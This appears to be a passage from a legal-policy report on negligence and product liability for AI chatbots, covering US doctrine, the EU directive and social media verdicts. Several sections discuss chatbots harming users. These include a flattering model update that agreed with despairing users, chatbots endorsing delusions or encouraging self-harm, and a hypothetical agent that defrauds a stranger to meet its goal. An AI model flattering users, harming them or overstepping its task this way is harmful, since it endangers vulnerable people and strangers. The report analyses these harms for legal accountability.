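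Sharkey's answer works when the plaintiff can point to a choice that made the model worse, such as training it on users' approval. It works less well when the only complaint is that the company should have tested the model more, because testing doesn't change a model unless someone acts on the results. Ramakrishnan also points out that some failures, such as employing too few people to review suspicious use, involve no defect in the model. And product liability covers only products that a company sells or distributes, so it wouldn't apply if a developer used a model internally as a sales agent and the model encouraged a deluded customer to attack his brother. Negligence law would cover both cases.

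### What an alternative design would be

Someone who came to harm after using the flattering GPT-4o update, which OpenAI withdrew in 2025, could propose at least four alternative designs.

The older model would be the easiest alternative design for the plaintiff to defend. It already existed, OpenAI knew what it cost to run, and millions of people had used it. In a federal court, the plaintiff couldn't use the withdrawal of the new model to prove a defect, because the rules of evidence exclude safety improvements made after an injury to avoid discouraging them. That rule doesn't exclude the older model, which predates the injury. The company's best reply would be that the new model was better at something else that matters for safety, such as answering medical questions.

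The plaintiff could also propose a different training objective that gives less weight to whether users liked an answer. But nobody has trained that model. An expert could run a smaller experiment, as Ibrahim and colleagues did to study warmth in models. The developer would then object that the result might not apply to its much larger model. To answer that, the expert would need the developer's weights and data, and a lot of computing power.

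A filter is a separate program that checks messages and can replace a dangerous reply with, for example, a crisis line number. An expert can test a filter on old conversations without retraining anything. Its main drawback is false alarms. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is dangerous, and the filter catches 90% of those but also interrupts 1% of the others. In a million conversations, it would catch 900 dangerous ones and interrupt 9,990 harmless ones, some of them with people who were getting useful help.

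An age limit helps a plaintiff only if they were under age and an age check would have stopped them. It also reduces adults' privacy, since they have to prove their age. Courts may find it easier to accept than changes to what a chatbot says. According to the Drug and Device Law Blog (2025), the judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* allowed claims about design features such as inadequate age verification, but not claims about the chatbot's expressive output.

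An alternative design that would have saved the plaintiff can still fail, because a comment to section 2 of the Third Restatement requires courts to consider the product's overall safety. The alternative fails if it would have introduced other dangers at least as great. In the invented example of the warm chatbot, suppose a filter would have prevented 100 of the 150 extra self-harm events, but 30 other people would have harmed themselves after the chatbot cut them off. The filter would still have prevented a net 70 events, and a jury could accept it. If the filter would have prevented 30 events and caused 100, a plaintiff whom it would have saved should lose.

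An expert could begin by replaying the conversation up to the harmful reply. Models choose their words partly at random, so the expert would need to generate perhaps 1,000 replies from both the released model and the older one. If the released model encouraged self-harm in 40 replies and the older one in four, the older design did so a tenth as often at that point in the conversation. But a user who receives a different reply will write something different next, so nobody can replay the rest of the conversation as it would have gone. A safer reply to one user also doesn't show that there would have been fewer injuries overall. The best evidence about overall injuries would probably be the developer's own data, if it gave the update to some users before others and recorded what happened. A US plaintiff can get such data only through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must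 hand over relevant documents.

Warning claims need less engineering, but causation can be hard to prove because a plaintiff may have to show that they would have heeded a better warning. Ramakrishnan notes that courts have eased this burden, for instance by presuming that people heed adequate warnings. That presumption would be rather generous to the plaintiff if the user was in despair and had already ignored several messages recommending a crisis line.

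### Whether one bad answer is a manufacturing defect

Suppose a model answers a medical question correctly 9,999 times out of 10,000, and once recommends a dangerous dose of paracetamol. To the person who takes that dose, the answer looks much like the exploding bottle, because it was a rare failure in a generally good product and the user had no way to spot it. Traynor's reasons for strict liability seem to apply too, since the developer can insure against such errors and spread the cost among its customers.

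But an inspector can find a crack in a bottle before anyone is hurt, by comparing it with the intended bottle, whereas the bad answer came from the same weights as the good ones, through the same partly random choice of words. Every user faced the same one-in-10,000 risk. The risk is therefore part of the design, and the plaintiff would have to show that another design had a lower error rate at acceptable cost.

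The argument for treating a harmful answer as a design problem seems stronger, although AI services can also have manufacturing defects. In August 2025, a misconfiguration on some of Anthropic's servers made Claude models occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. If one of those answers had injured someone, jurors could have compared it with the same model's output on a correctly configured server.

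When a product fails for unknown reasons, the malfunction doctrine says jurors may infer a defect if the accident is of a kind that doesn't normally happen without one. *Law Proofing the Future* gives the example of Toyota cars that accelerated suddenly. A federal judge let that litigation continue even though the plaintiffs' expert couldn't identify a precise software bug. Ramakrishnan would bring a similar rule into negligence law. If a model did something closely resembling an intentional tort or a crime, or clearly violated legitimate expectations of safety, the plaintiff could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness.

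This rule would help the family of a user if a chatbot had plainly endorsed the user's psychotic delusions. It would probably do less for the person who took too much paracetamol, because doctors and reference books also get doses wrong occasionally, and a single wrong dose doesn't show that anything unusual happened inside the model.

### Geistfeld's perfection tax

Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, argued in July 2026 that applying the Third Restatement's idea of a malfunction could penalise developers for making AI safer. Courts may give his view some weight because he is the reporter, or lead drafter, of the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI.

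His argument begins with the history of section 402A, which lawyers widely assume was written for manufacturing defects. The Third Restatement therefore defines a manufacturing defect as a departure from the product's design, and so from the maker's "manifest intent", or what the maker evidently wanted the product to be. Nearly all malfunctions in physical goods come from manufacturing defects, so the drafters defined malfunctions the same way. This made the consumer-expectations test seem redundant, so they discarded it.

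That definition works for an airbag. The manufacturer intends the bag to inflate in response to particular physical triggers. If it does so and a passenger is still hurt, the airbag has not malfunctioned. But developers usually express an AI safety measure as a goal of prevention, such as "do not crash" or "filter harmful content". The manifest intent is then the safe outcome, so the measure has malfunctioned whenever the harm occurs. The developer is strictly liable, however carefully it designed the measure and even if the failure was unavoidable. Geistfeld calls this a perfection tax.

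A hypothetical example shows when the tax would change what a developer does. Suppose a chatbot with no filter contributes to 100 injuries a year, each costing $1 million, and a filter costing $5 million a year would prevent 90 of them. A developer that installs the filter pays $5 million for it and $10 million for the remaining ten injuries, or $15 million in total. A developer that leaves it out pays nothing unless the injured people can prove a design defect, in which case it pays $100 million. If their chance of proving one is below 15%, leaving out the filter is cheaper on average.

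The incentive is worse for a safeguard that only partly works, as is true of many AI safeguards. If the filter were free but prevented only half the injuries, the developer would owe $50 million after installing it. Installing it would save money only if plaintiffs had a better than even chance of winning against an unfiltered chatbot. But once most companies use a filter, a plaintiff can point to it as a reasonable alternative design, so leaving it out becomes riskier. The tax should therefore discourage new and unproven safeguards more than standard ones.

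A court might also avoid the problem by describing the developer's intent more narrowly. Developers set a filter's threshold knowing that some harmful messages will get through, because a stricter setting would block too many harmless ones. The developer could argue that it intended to build a filter that misses one harmful message in 200, so a miss at this rate is not a malfunction. Geistfeld's worry is justified if judges look at the developer's stated goal and ignore how the filter was designed to perform.

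He proposes returning to what he takes to be the original meaning of section 402A. Building on research by Michael Green, he traces the section to a warranty that tort law itself attaches to a product. A contractual warranty may protect only the buyer, lapse if the buyer is slow to complain, or be cancelled by a disclaimer. The tort warranty has none of these limits, and a product breaches it by performing more dangerously than consumers expect. Consumers adequately warned of a product's inherent dangers don't expect it to eliminate all risk, so a single harmful answer would not by itself count as a malfunction.

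If warnings determine what consumers expect, a developer might lower the standard by writing more alarming ones. The maker of a companion chatbot could display a notice that it sometimes encourages self-harm, then claim that users should have expected it. Geistfeld partly answers this problem by referring to adequate warnings about inherent dangers, since a danger that a reasonable filter would have removed is not inherent. Under a comment to section 2 of the Third Restatement, warnings are also no substitute for a reasonably safe design, so a plaintiff could still bring a design claim.

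That deals with the crudest disclaimers but not with the people whom warnings don't help. Bystanders never see them, and a child or someone in a crisis may be unable to act on them. Warnings can also be too vague to tell users what to expect. A notice that a chatbot "can make mistakes" doesn't tell them whether to expect one dangerous answer in 100 or one in a million. Courts could require companies to state the rate, which would turn the warning into something like a promise. If a company announced one dangerous answer in a million and its chatbot gave one in 10,000, the product would have performed worse than consumers expected. But a single transcript can't establish the actual rate, so the injured person would again depend on the company's data.

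### The European directive

EU law has judged products by expectations since 1985. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) keeps that approach and rewrites the rest of the law to account for software. It covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive continues to apply to older ones. It is separate from the AI liability directive, which was withdrawn. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discuss the gaps left by that directive's absence.

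The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) defines software as a product, a question that is disputed in the United States. Its recitals, or explanatory paragraphs, add that software counts whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and that providers of AI systems count as manufacturers. Free and open-source software falls outside the directive unless someone supplies it commercially.

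Information, however, is not a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice held that a health tip printed in an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product, although it said to leave grated horseradish on the foot for hours instead of minutes and a reader who followed it was injured. If a chatbot gave the same advice, its developer might argue that the advice is information, and the injured user could reply that the software that produced it is a product. The recitals exclude "the content of digital files" such as e-books, but this doesn't clearly cover text that a program writes on request, so European courts will have to decide.

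A product is defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Judges ask what the public at large may expect, not what this user or the typical buyer did expect, so the test avoids the American difficulty with bystanders. They consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use, the needs of the intended users and any recall. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as the predictable behaviour of children. The claimant need not propose an alternative design, and a better product arriving later does not by itself make the earlier one defective.

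The directive also addresses Geistfeld's two problems. If a product's purpose is to prevent damage, as with a smoke alarm, courts must consider its failure to do so. But this is one factor among several, so a missed message wouldn't automatically make a filter defective. According to the recitals, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer cannot escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect.

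Courts must consider the effect of a product's ability to learn or acquire new features after release. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Normally a manufacturer can defend itself by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. It loses that defence if the defect came from software, an update or a missing safety update within its control, and it keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. A developer whose update makes its chatbot dangerously warm towards users therefore can't defend itself by showing that the chatbot was safe before the update.

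Updates can also bring an older product under the new rules. If an update or continuous learning substantially modifies a system, the law treats the modified version as newly released. Product safety rules may define what counts as substantial. If they don't, a modification is substantial if it creates or increases a hazard and changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee. A chatbot launched in 2024 could fall under the new directive if an update in 2027 substantially modified it.

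Two sets of rules help claimants who can't see inside the system, and the first concerns disclosure. A claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The order can cover documents that the defendant has to create by compiling data it already holds, which might include a table of harmful replies before and after an update.

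The second set consists of presumptions, which the defendant can try to rebut. A court presumes that a product is defective if the defendant fails to disclose the required evidence, if the product does not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. It also presumes that a defect caused the damage if the damage is "of a kind typically consistent with the defect". If the technical complexity of a case makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant needs to show only that a defect, or its causal role, is likely. The recitals mention AI specifically and do not require the claimant to explain how the system works.

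The presumption about causation could matter a great deal for the warm chatbot. The update caused 150 of that year's 1,150 self-harm events, or 13%, so no user could prove causation from that figure alone. But self-harm is consistent with a defect that makes a chatbot agree with despairing users, so a court might presume causation. If it did so for all 1,150 events, the developer would have to rebut the presumption case by case and might pay for far more harm than it caused. The recitals suggest a narrower reading, in which the presumption applies when the defect typically causes that kind of damage. Because self-harm has many other causes, a court could reasonably refuse to presume causation.

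Of a developer's other defences, the most important for AI is that the defect was impossible to discover given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a developer can't rely on its own ignorance. It must also show that the defect stayed undiscoverable for as long as the product was under its control. A company that is still updating a model therefore has to follow new research about the model's dangers. Member states can keep existing rules that deny this defence and introduce new ones for particular types of product if they can justify them. A defendant may owe less if the injured person was at fault, but not because a third party, such as a hacker, contributed to the damage.

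The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used only for work, and the loss of private data. Companies can't use contracts to exclude liability for these harms. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear any money its AI agent loses. The directive doesn't prevent this, because it excludes purely financial losses.

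Claimants will rely on the national laws that put the directive into effect. If a state misses the December deadline for passing them, an injured person generally can't enforce the directive itself against a private company. National judges must still interpret existing law to fit the directive as far as they can, and the person may be able to claim compensation from the state for its delay.

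## Whether the developer took reasonable care

In a negligence claim, unlike a defect claim, the jury judges the company's conduct rather than its product. It asks whether a reasonable company in the same position would have done more to prevent the harm. Lawyers still argue this question largely in terms that the American judge Learned Hand set out in two cases about boats.

### The Hand formula

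In January 1944 the *Anna C*, a barge loaded with flour, broke loose in New York harbour after a tug's crew adjusted its mooring lines. It struck a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in the barge's hull. Nearby tugs could have pumped out the water, but the bargee had gone ashore 21 hours earlier and nobody was aboard to tell them about the leak, so the barge sank. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner shared the blame for leaving it unattended.

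He compared three quantities: the probability of an accident (P), the loss if it happens (L) and the burden of preventing it (B). A defendant is negligent if it leaves out a precaution when

B < P × L

Hand had no figures to put into the formula. He concluded that the owner should have kept someone aboard during daylight working hours.

In the warm chatbot example, suppose that a safeguard costing $200 million a year would prevent all 150 extra self-harm events, and that a court values the harm from each at $2 million. With 10 million users, P is 0.000015 per user, so P × L is $30 a year per user. The safeguard costs $20 a year per user, so reasonable care requires it.

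Now suppose the evidence available before the release pointed to only 50 extra events. P × L falls to $10 per user, or $100 million in total, so the company was not negligent in leaving out the safeguard, even though the update later injured 150 people. With these costs, the verdict changes at 100 expected events. A jury should use the estimate a reasonable company would have made at the time, so the later count of injuries doesn't settle whether the company was negligent.

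A company can't rely on a low estimate that it reached by failing to investigate. If a reasonable company would have run a test, and that test would have pointed to 150 events, the jury should use 150. The estimate can also change after release. If user reports point to 150 events by the third month, the company becomes negligent by continuing without the safeguard.

The plaintiff can choose which omitted precaution to complain about. Suppose a $20 million filter would have prevented a third of the extra events. Even on the low estimate of 50 events, it would have prevented about $33 million of harm, so the company should have installed it. But the plaintiff would then have trouble proving causation, because the filter would have had only a one-in-three chance of preventing any particular extra event.

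In real trials, jurors rarely hear the formula. Under California's standard instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, they decide what "a reasonably careful person" would have done. People also disagree about the dollar value of a death, or of a comforting conversation that a filter interrupts. Those lost conversations belong in B, along with the engineers' wages. The formula is probably most useful as a list of the facts the two sides should argue about.

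### Custom, statutes and professional practice

*An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) explains that courts treat an industry's custom as evidence of reasonable care but keep the final decision for themselves. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tug owners had lost barges in a storm after their crews, who lacked working radios, missed the weather forecasts. Some tugs carried radios at the time, but there was no general custom of doing so. Judge Learned Hand still held the owners negligent, because a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

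When OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update, none of its release tests tracked sycophancy. If no other developer had such a test, OpenAI could cite that in its defence, but a jury could still decide that the whole industry should have been testing for it. If a competitor had one, a plaintiff could use it to show that testing was practical. Hurwitz and Lu add that custom is valuable because it reflects what an industry has learned from experience, and a young industry hasn't learned much yet.

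Lawsuits can also change what is customary. When X-rays arrived in the 1890s, many doctors regarded them as a toy. Courts began to accept X-ray images as evidence in 1897, and surgeons were soon told to X-ray difficult cases, if only to protect themselves. A few verdicts against chatbot companies could make a safety test customary in the same way.

Under a rule called negligence per se, breaking a statute can by itself prove carelessness if the legislature meant the statute to protect people like the plaintiff from this kind of harm. A law requiring headlights at night meets that condition when an unlit car hits someone. But in *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), where a patient was injured during treatment by a man with no medical licence, New York's highest court held that the missing licence did not prove that the treatment was careless.

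That limit matters for the new AI statutes. California and New York require the largest developers to publish plans for dealing with catastrophic risks, such as a model that carries out a cyberattack. A developer that published no plan would be breaking the law, but the family of a user who self-harmed would struggle to show that the legislature meant the law to prevent this kind of harm. The family might have a stronger claim under California's law on companion chatbots, which lets people sue over certain injuries.

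Courts defer more to the customs of doctors and lawyers than to those of tug owners. In a malpractice case, the court generally asks whether the defendant followed a practice that the profession accepts, and relies on other members of the profession to describe it, so custom largely defines reasonable care. AI developers would benefit from the same deference, but they don't currently receive it.

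### How courts use technical standards

A technical standard is an agreed way of doing something, often written down by an industry body. Two of the best known for AI are the Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the US government's standards agency (NIST), and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard against which companies can be certified. Both are mainly about how a company should manage risk, and neither sets a limit on how often a chatbot may give a dangerous answer.

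To find out what courts do with such documents, Hurwitz and Lu searched the legal database Westlaw for phrases such as "industry standard" near "liability". They read the results and kept 107 cases that discussed standards in a relevant way. They then gave ChatGPT their case summaries and outlines, asked it to look for further patterns, and had it draft their findings, which they revised. At one point they told it that at least one citation was wrong and asked it to find the error.

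They found that complying with a standard almost never wins a case for the defendant, and that breaking one is rarely enough for the plaintiff to win. "Almost never" is their judgment from reading the cases, since they sorted the arguments into categories but didn't count the results. The sample also leaves out cases that ended without a reported decision, including most settlements, so it could miss companies that settled quickly because they broke a standard. Still, the finding fits the older doctrine, and it recurs in cases about ladders, forklifts and power lines.

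Whether a party can rely on a later standard depends on what the party is trying to prove. In *Fillingane v. Siemens* (2002), Mississippi's Supreme Court held that an engineering standard published in 1975 could not by itself show what the industry had known in 1974. In *Sappington v. Skyjack* (2008), a federal appeals court let the plaintiff use a later standard to show that a safer design had been feasible. If an industry body published a test for sycophancy in 2027, a plaintiff injured in 2025 could perhaps cite it to show that testing had been possible, but would need other evidence that the developer should have known of the danger.

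A plaintiff can also offer a company's departure from its usual safety practice as evidence of negligence if the departure increased the risk. But a court won't necessarily treat an ambitious internal policy as a legal duty. It will usually ask whether someone relied on the policy or whether adopting it increased the danger.

Compliance still helps a defendant, because courts often refuse to award punitive damages against a company that followed the relevant standards. A few state laws also presume that a compliant product is safe. In most AI cases, Hurwitz and Lu expect standards to matter mainly through expert witnesses, who will use them to explain what competent development looks like. A company could show that it had a certified process for managing risk, and the plaintiff's expert could reply that the process never covered what the chatbot would say to a suicidal teenager.

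### Examining the people who build AI

*Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) argues that the law should pay more attention to the people who design, test and maintain AI systems. Many proposed rules depend on technical facts, such as the computing power used to train a model, or on whether the product is defective. Choi thinks this lets engineers distance themselves from the harm their work causes. Negligence law would require everyone who trains models, from hobbyists to paid experts, to know what a reasonably prudent modeller knows. Ignorance of a common technique would be no excuse, but nobody would have to adopt research that the field had not yet absorbed.

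This approach avoids some of the difficulties of a design claim. In the GPT-4o case, a jury could ask who approved the update, what they knew, and why they went ahead despite the expert testers' doubts. Perhaps a reasonable team would have taken another week to investigate those doubts. Jurors are used to judging people's decisions, and they would not need to identify a flaw in the model's weights or imagine a different model.

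The main objection, which Choi concedes, is that software engineers have never agreed on what reasonable care is. Despite long efforts to define it, the field remains split into factions, with little evidence that any one approach is safer. Reasonable care may be easier to define for AI, because the successful developers are few and use similar methods. But NIST acknowledges in its framework a "current lack of consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods". If experts can't agree on how to measure safety, each side in a lawsuit can hire one who supports it.

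The objection is stronger against some claims than others. A jury can decide that a manager should have followed up a specific warning without a general theory of good software engineering, but it needs something like one if the plaintiff claims that the company spent too little on testing overall.

Choi suggests judging AI developers as courts judge doctors. A developer would meet the standard if it followed an established practice in the field, even one that other experts disapproved of. This would allow different approaches while forcing developers to explain their customs in court. Courts could still punish practices that nobody defends, and Choi proposes compiling a list of the worst ones, as the Federal Trade Commission has begun to do for cybersecurity.

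A handful of companies would be setting this standard for themselves while racing one another to release new models. *The T.J. Hooper* was meant to solve that problem. Medicine has many more practitioners, and a licensing board can stop a bad doctor from practising. AI engineers have no such board, which is one reason Hurwitz and Lu doubt that courts will defer to them. The list of worst practices seems the better idea, and courts could use it without adopting the rest of the proposal.

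### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

Ramakrishnan also wants negligence to be the main basis of AI liability, partly because it covers cases that product liability may miss, such as harm from a stolen model. Negligence also lets a court consider benefits to people who never pay the developer. Suppose a company releases a model that finds security flaws. Some criminals will use it, but many more people may be safer because defenders use it too. If the company had to pay for all the harm but couldn't charge for all the benefit, it might not release the model.

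Another argument for negligence is that it can give a company more reason to take care than strict liability does when a disaster would cost more than the company could pay. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets and a possible catastrophe that would cost $200 billion. A $10 million safety programme would leave a 1% chance of catastrophe, and a $50 million programme would leave a 0.5% chance. Under strict liability, choosing the $50 million programme costs the company an extra $40 million but reduces its expected losses by only $25 million, because it can't lose more than $5 billion. Under negligence, if courts accept the $50 million programme as reasonable, a company that adopts it owes nothing, so the extra $40 million saves it an expected loss of $50 million.

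The example also shows that this advantage is limited. By Hand's formula, the middle programme isn't good enough, because spending another $150 million would prevent $800 million of expected harm. But if courts insisted on the $200 million programme, the company would save money by choosing the cheapest one and risking bankruptcy, which would cost it $60 million in total on average. Negligence therefore helps only if the required precautions are cheap compared with what the company could lose. Ramakrishnan accepts that liability of any kind can't deal adequately with harms this large, and wants regulators to make developers investigate and reduce them in advance.

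Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability for advanced AI, thinks negligence has a more basic gap. If nobody knows how to prevent a model's dangerous behaviour, the developer has not failed to take any reasonable precaution. Ramakrishnan replies that the developer could have kept the model off the market. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court took a similar view of medicines in *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), holding that a company is negligent if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use.

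In Hand's terms, the burden of this precaution is what people lose by not having the model. For the warm update, that burden was small, since users could have kept the previous version. For a new model that diagnoses disease unusually well, it could be enormous, and a careful company might release the model knowing that some of its mistakes will injure people. Ramakrishnan's reply therefore closes Weil's gap only where the danger outweighs the benefits.

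### The malfunction doctrine

The first of Ramakrishnan's two proposed changes to negligence law concerns duty. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to keep an online business profitable, and the agent does so by defrauding a stranger. The stranger has lost only money, and companies generally have no duty to take care to avoid causing purely financial loss to people they have no relationship with, so even a very careless developer might not be liable. Ramakrishnan would give developers a duty to take care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a human did them. New York's highest court took a step in this direction when it let a fraud victim sue an investment bank for negligently supervising the employee responsible.

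The other change is to bring product law's malfunction doctrine into negligence. A case could then go to the jury solely on evidence that an AI system did something resembling serious human wrongdoing or clearly breached safety expectations, such as encouraging a user to commit suicide or telling a psychotic user that he is right to believe his mother is plotting to kill him. In a stronger version, the developer would also have to persuade the jury that it had taken reasonable care.

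Negligence law already has a rule like this, called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). In the classic English case, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man in the street. He didn't have to show who had let go of it, because barrels don't usually fall out of windows unless somebody has been careless.

Ramakrishnan thinks that most victims of such malfunctions could eventually prove carelessness, but that the cost of doing so reduces what they can get in a settlement and may stop them from suing. They may also struggle to find an expert, because many independent testers used to work for the big developers, may still own shares in them, and need their permission to study the models.

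The doctrine brings outcomes into negligence law, because what the model did after release becomes evidence of what the company did beforehand. The developer can still win by showing that it was careful. But a jury that has just read a chatbot's messages to a teenager who died may give little weight to the company's testing procedures. Under the stronger version, the developer would also lose if the evidence were evenly balanced. Ramakrishnan acknowledges that the change would bring negligence somewhat closer to strict liability in practice.

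Whether it is fair to infer carelessness from a harmful incident depends on how much difference care makes. Suppose a careful company and a careless one have equally popular chatbots. If the careless company's chatbot encourages suicide 100 times a year and the careful company's does so five times, about 95% of the incidents involve the careless company, and a jury would usually be right to infer carelessness. But if the best available methods only reduce the number to 60, more than a third of the incidents involve a company that did nothing wrong. Nobody has published figures like these, and the second case can't be ruled out because alignment training carries over so unreliably to new situations.

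A careful developer's natural defence would be to show that its model misbehaves less often than others. Ramakrishnan is sceptical of using such comparisons to define negligence by a model. If nearly all doctors use the same diagnostic model, comparing its error rate with theirs just compares the model with itself. But the comparisons could still be useful evidence of whether a developer took care, and it is hard to see how a jury could judge the inference without them.

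The doctrine would also do little for most people harmed by the warm chatbot. It depends on shocking conduct in a particular conversation, and the update might have caused its 150 extra self-harm events through thousands of mildly agreeable replies, none of which would shock a jury. The doctrine would, however, apply to a chatbot that encouraged one user to die, even if it prevented far more suicides than it caused. So the doctrine lets an outcome stand in for proof of carelessness, but that outcome is a single act by the model, not the total amount of harm.

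### Two attempts to state the law

The American Law Institute is writing a set of principles on these questions, with Geistfeld and Ramakrishnan as reporters. Its *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* explains that there are too few decided cases for a Restatement, so the drafters are working out how existing tort law should apply to AI. The project covers bodily injury and property damage, so it leaves out the victim of the fraudulent agent, for whom Ramakrishnan would create a new duty.

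In Consumer Finance Monitor's *AI Liability Comes Into Focus*, a spring 2026 podcast interview, Geistfeld said the first draft was about to go to roughly 60 advisers, including lawyers for the leading AI companies. It would then need approval from the Institute's Council and a vote of its members. One draft section would require anyone who distributes, provides or releases an AI model or system to take reasonable care. Geistfeld expected the whole project to take about a decade but thought courts would start citing the drafts well before then.

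The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which explains how English law is likely to apply to new technology, published a draft statement on harm from AI and took comments until 13 February 2026. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the taskforce thinks ordinary negligence law can handle most cases. A court would ask whether the defendant took reasonable steps to choose a suitable model, and whether using AI at all was reasonable. The taskforce accepts that it may be hard to judge how much care went into a system whose workings are opaque even to its developers. It also thinks a developer will rarely be liable when someone deliberately misuses a general-purpose model.

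The draft is more specific about professionals who use AI. A lawyer or accountant who doesn't check a new system before using it for clients, or doesn't oversee its output, is likely to be negligent. A professional could also be negligent for not using AI if a reasonable colleague would have.

Negligence matters more in England than in the United States or the EU because injured people have fewer other grounds for suing. The taskforce thinks that the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which makes producers strictly liable for defective products, probably doesn't cover AI software that isn't part of a physical object. Someone in London injured by a chatbot would therefore usually have to prove carelessness, unless a contract gave them a better claim. In an EU country that has adopted the new product liability directive, the same person could sue over a defect without proving carelessness. The Law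 Commission, which recommends changes to the law in England and Wales, planned to consult on reforming the 1987 Act in the second half of 2026 and expected its review to consider software.

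## How courts have judged social media and chatbots

In March 2026, juries in Los Angeles and New Mexico became the first in the United States to hold social media companies liable for harm to young users. The Los Angeles jury applied ordinary negligence law to the design of an app, and many people suing chatbot companies want courts to do the same with chatbots.

### The K.G.M. trial

The plaintiff, known in court as K.G.M., was a 20-year-old Californian who had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at 11. She testified that she used the apps compulsively and developed depression and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with flaws in one's appearance. She sued Google, which owns YouTube, and Meta, which owns Instagram. She also sued Snap and TikTok, which settled before the trial.

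A federal law, Section 230, generally protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. K.G.M.'s lawyers therefore attacked features the companies had built themselves, such as infinite scroll, autoplay, constant notifications and beauty filters. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) describes the internal documents they showed the jury. In one, someone at Meta wrote that to "win big with teens" the company had to bring them in "as tweens". According to another, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep coming back to Instagram as to competing apps, although the minimum age was 13.

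That memo is good evidence that Meta knew children below its own age limit were using the app. It is much weaker evidence of harm, because children also keep returning to things that are good for them. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told the jury that safety had always been a priority, and asked why people would keep using a product that gave them a bad experience. K.G.M. said she had kept using it because she was addicted.

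The companies mainly disputed causation. K.G.M.'s medical records indicated emotional and physical abuse at home, and her therapist had never recorded social media as a factor in her problems. The companies also argued that there is no scientific proof that social media causes mental illness. But the jury had to decide whether the apps were a "substantial factor" in her struggles, not the only cause, so it could believe everything the companies said about her home life and still find for her.

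The argument about scientific proof concerns users in general, but the jury had to decide about one woman, K.G.M. Even if a large study found that Instagram has little effect on the average teenager, she could be one of a minority whom it badly affected. She might also have become depressed without it. Jurors couldn't observe how she would have fared without the app, so they had to rely on testimony and records. The verdict is therefore poor evidence of how much harm Instagram does overall.

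On 25 March the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing their platforms and in failing to warn users. It awarded $3 million in compensation, 70% from Meta and 30% from YouTube. According to KFI AM 640's *Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether Liability Case* (2026), jurors also found that the companies had acted with malice, and then heard evidence on punitive damages. They added another $3 million in the same proportions, bringing the totals to $4.2 million for Meta and $1.8 million for YouTube. The compensation thus depended on negligent design and warnings and on proof of harm to one person, while the punitive damages depended on the companies' state of mind.

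On 9 June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl denied Google and Meta a new trial. Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026) reports that she held that Section 230 doesn't cover the companies' design choices, and pointed out that the court had repeatedly told jurors not to consider content. Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), a press release from the plaintiff's lawyers, quotes her finding that Meta had shown "willful and conscious disregard" for the safety of minors. Both companies plan to appeal the verdict.

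The appeal will probably depend on whether design can be separated from content. A beauty filter can make a girl dislike her face whatever other people post. Infinite scroll is harder to separate from content, because an endless feed of dull posts would addict almost nobody. Meta can argue that a jury that blames the scroll is in practice blaming the posts. K.G.M. can reply that a casino's layout is also harmless without the gambling, but the owner still chose the layout.

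The case was a bellwether, a test case whose result helps both sides estimate what similar claims are worth. About 2,000 other suits by parents and school districts were pending at the time. If each ended with the same award, which is unlikely, the defendants would owe $12 billion.

### New Mexico's case against Meta

The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million. The state had sued under its consumer protection laws, arguing that Meta misled the public about the safety of its platforms and concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation on them. ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026) reports that the jury found thousands of violations, each counted separately towards the penalty.

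This claim rested on what Meta knew and what it told people. The state didn't have to prove that Instagram had injured any particular child, so the argument over causation that dominated K.G.M.'s trial mattered much less. The penalty also wasn't a measure of harm, so a company could owe more for misleading the public thousands of times about a fairly safe product than for doing so once about a deadly one.

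In the trial's second phase, a judge considered whether Meta had created a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the community's health or safety. In early August the judge ordered Meta to pay a further $567 million to address the harm to young people. This payment is closer to an outcome-based remedy, because it is meant to repair damage. The judge also imposed design requirements, including warnings, restrictions on AI chatbots, and a limit of 90 hours a month (about three hours a day) for users under 18. Meta disagrees with the verdict.

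### Meta's settlement with the states

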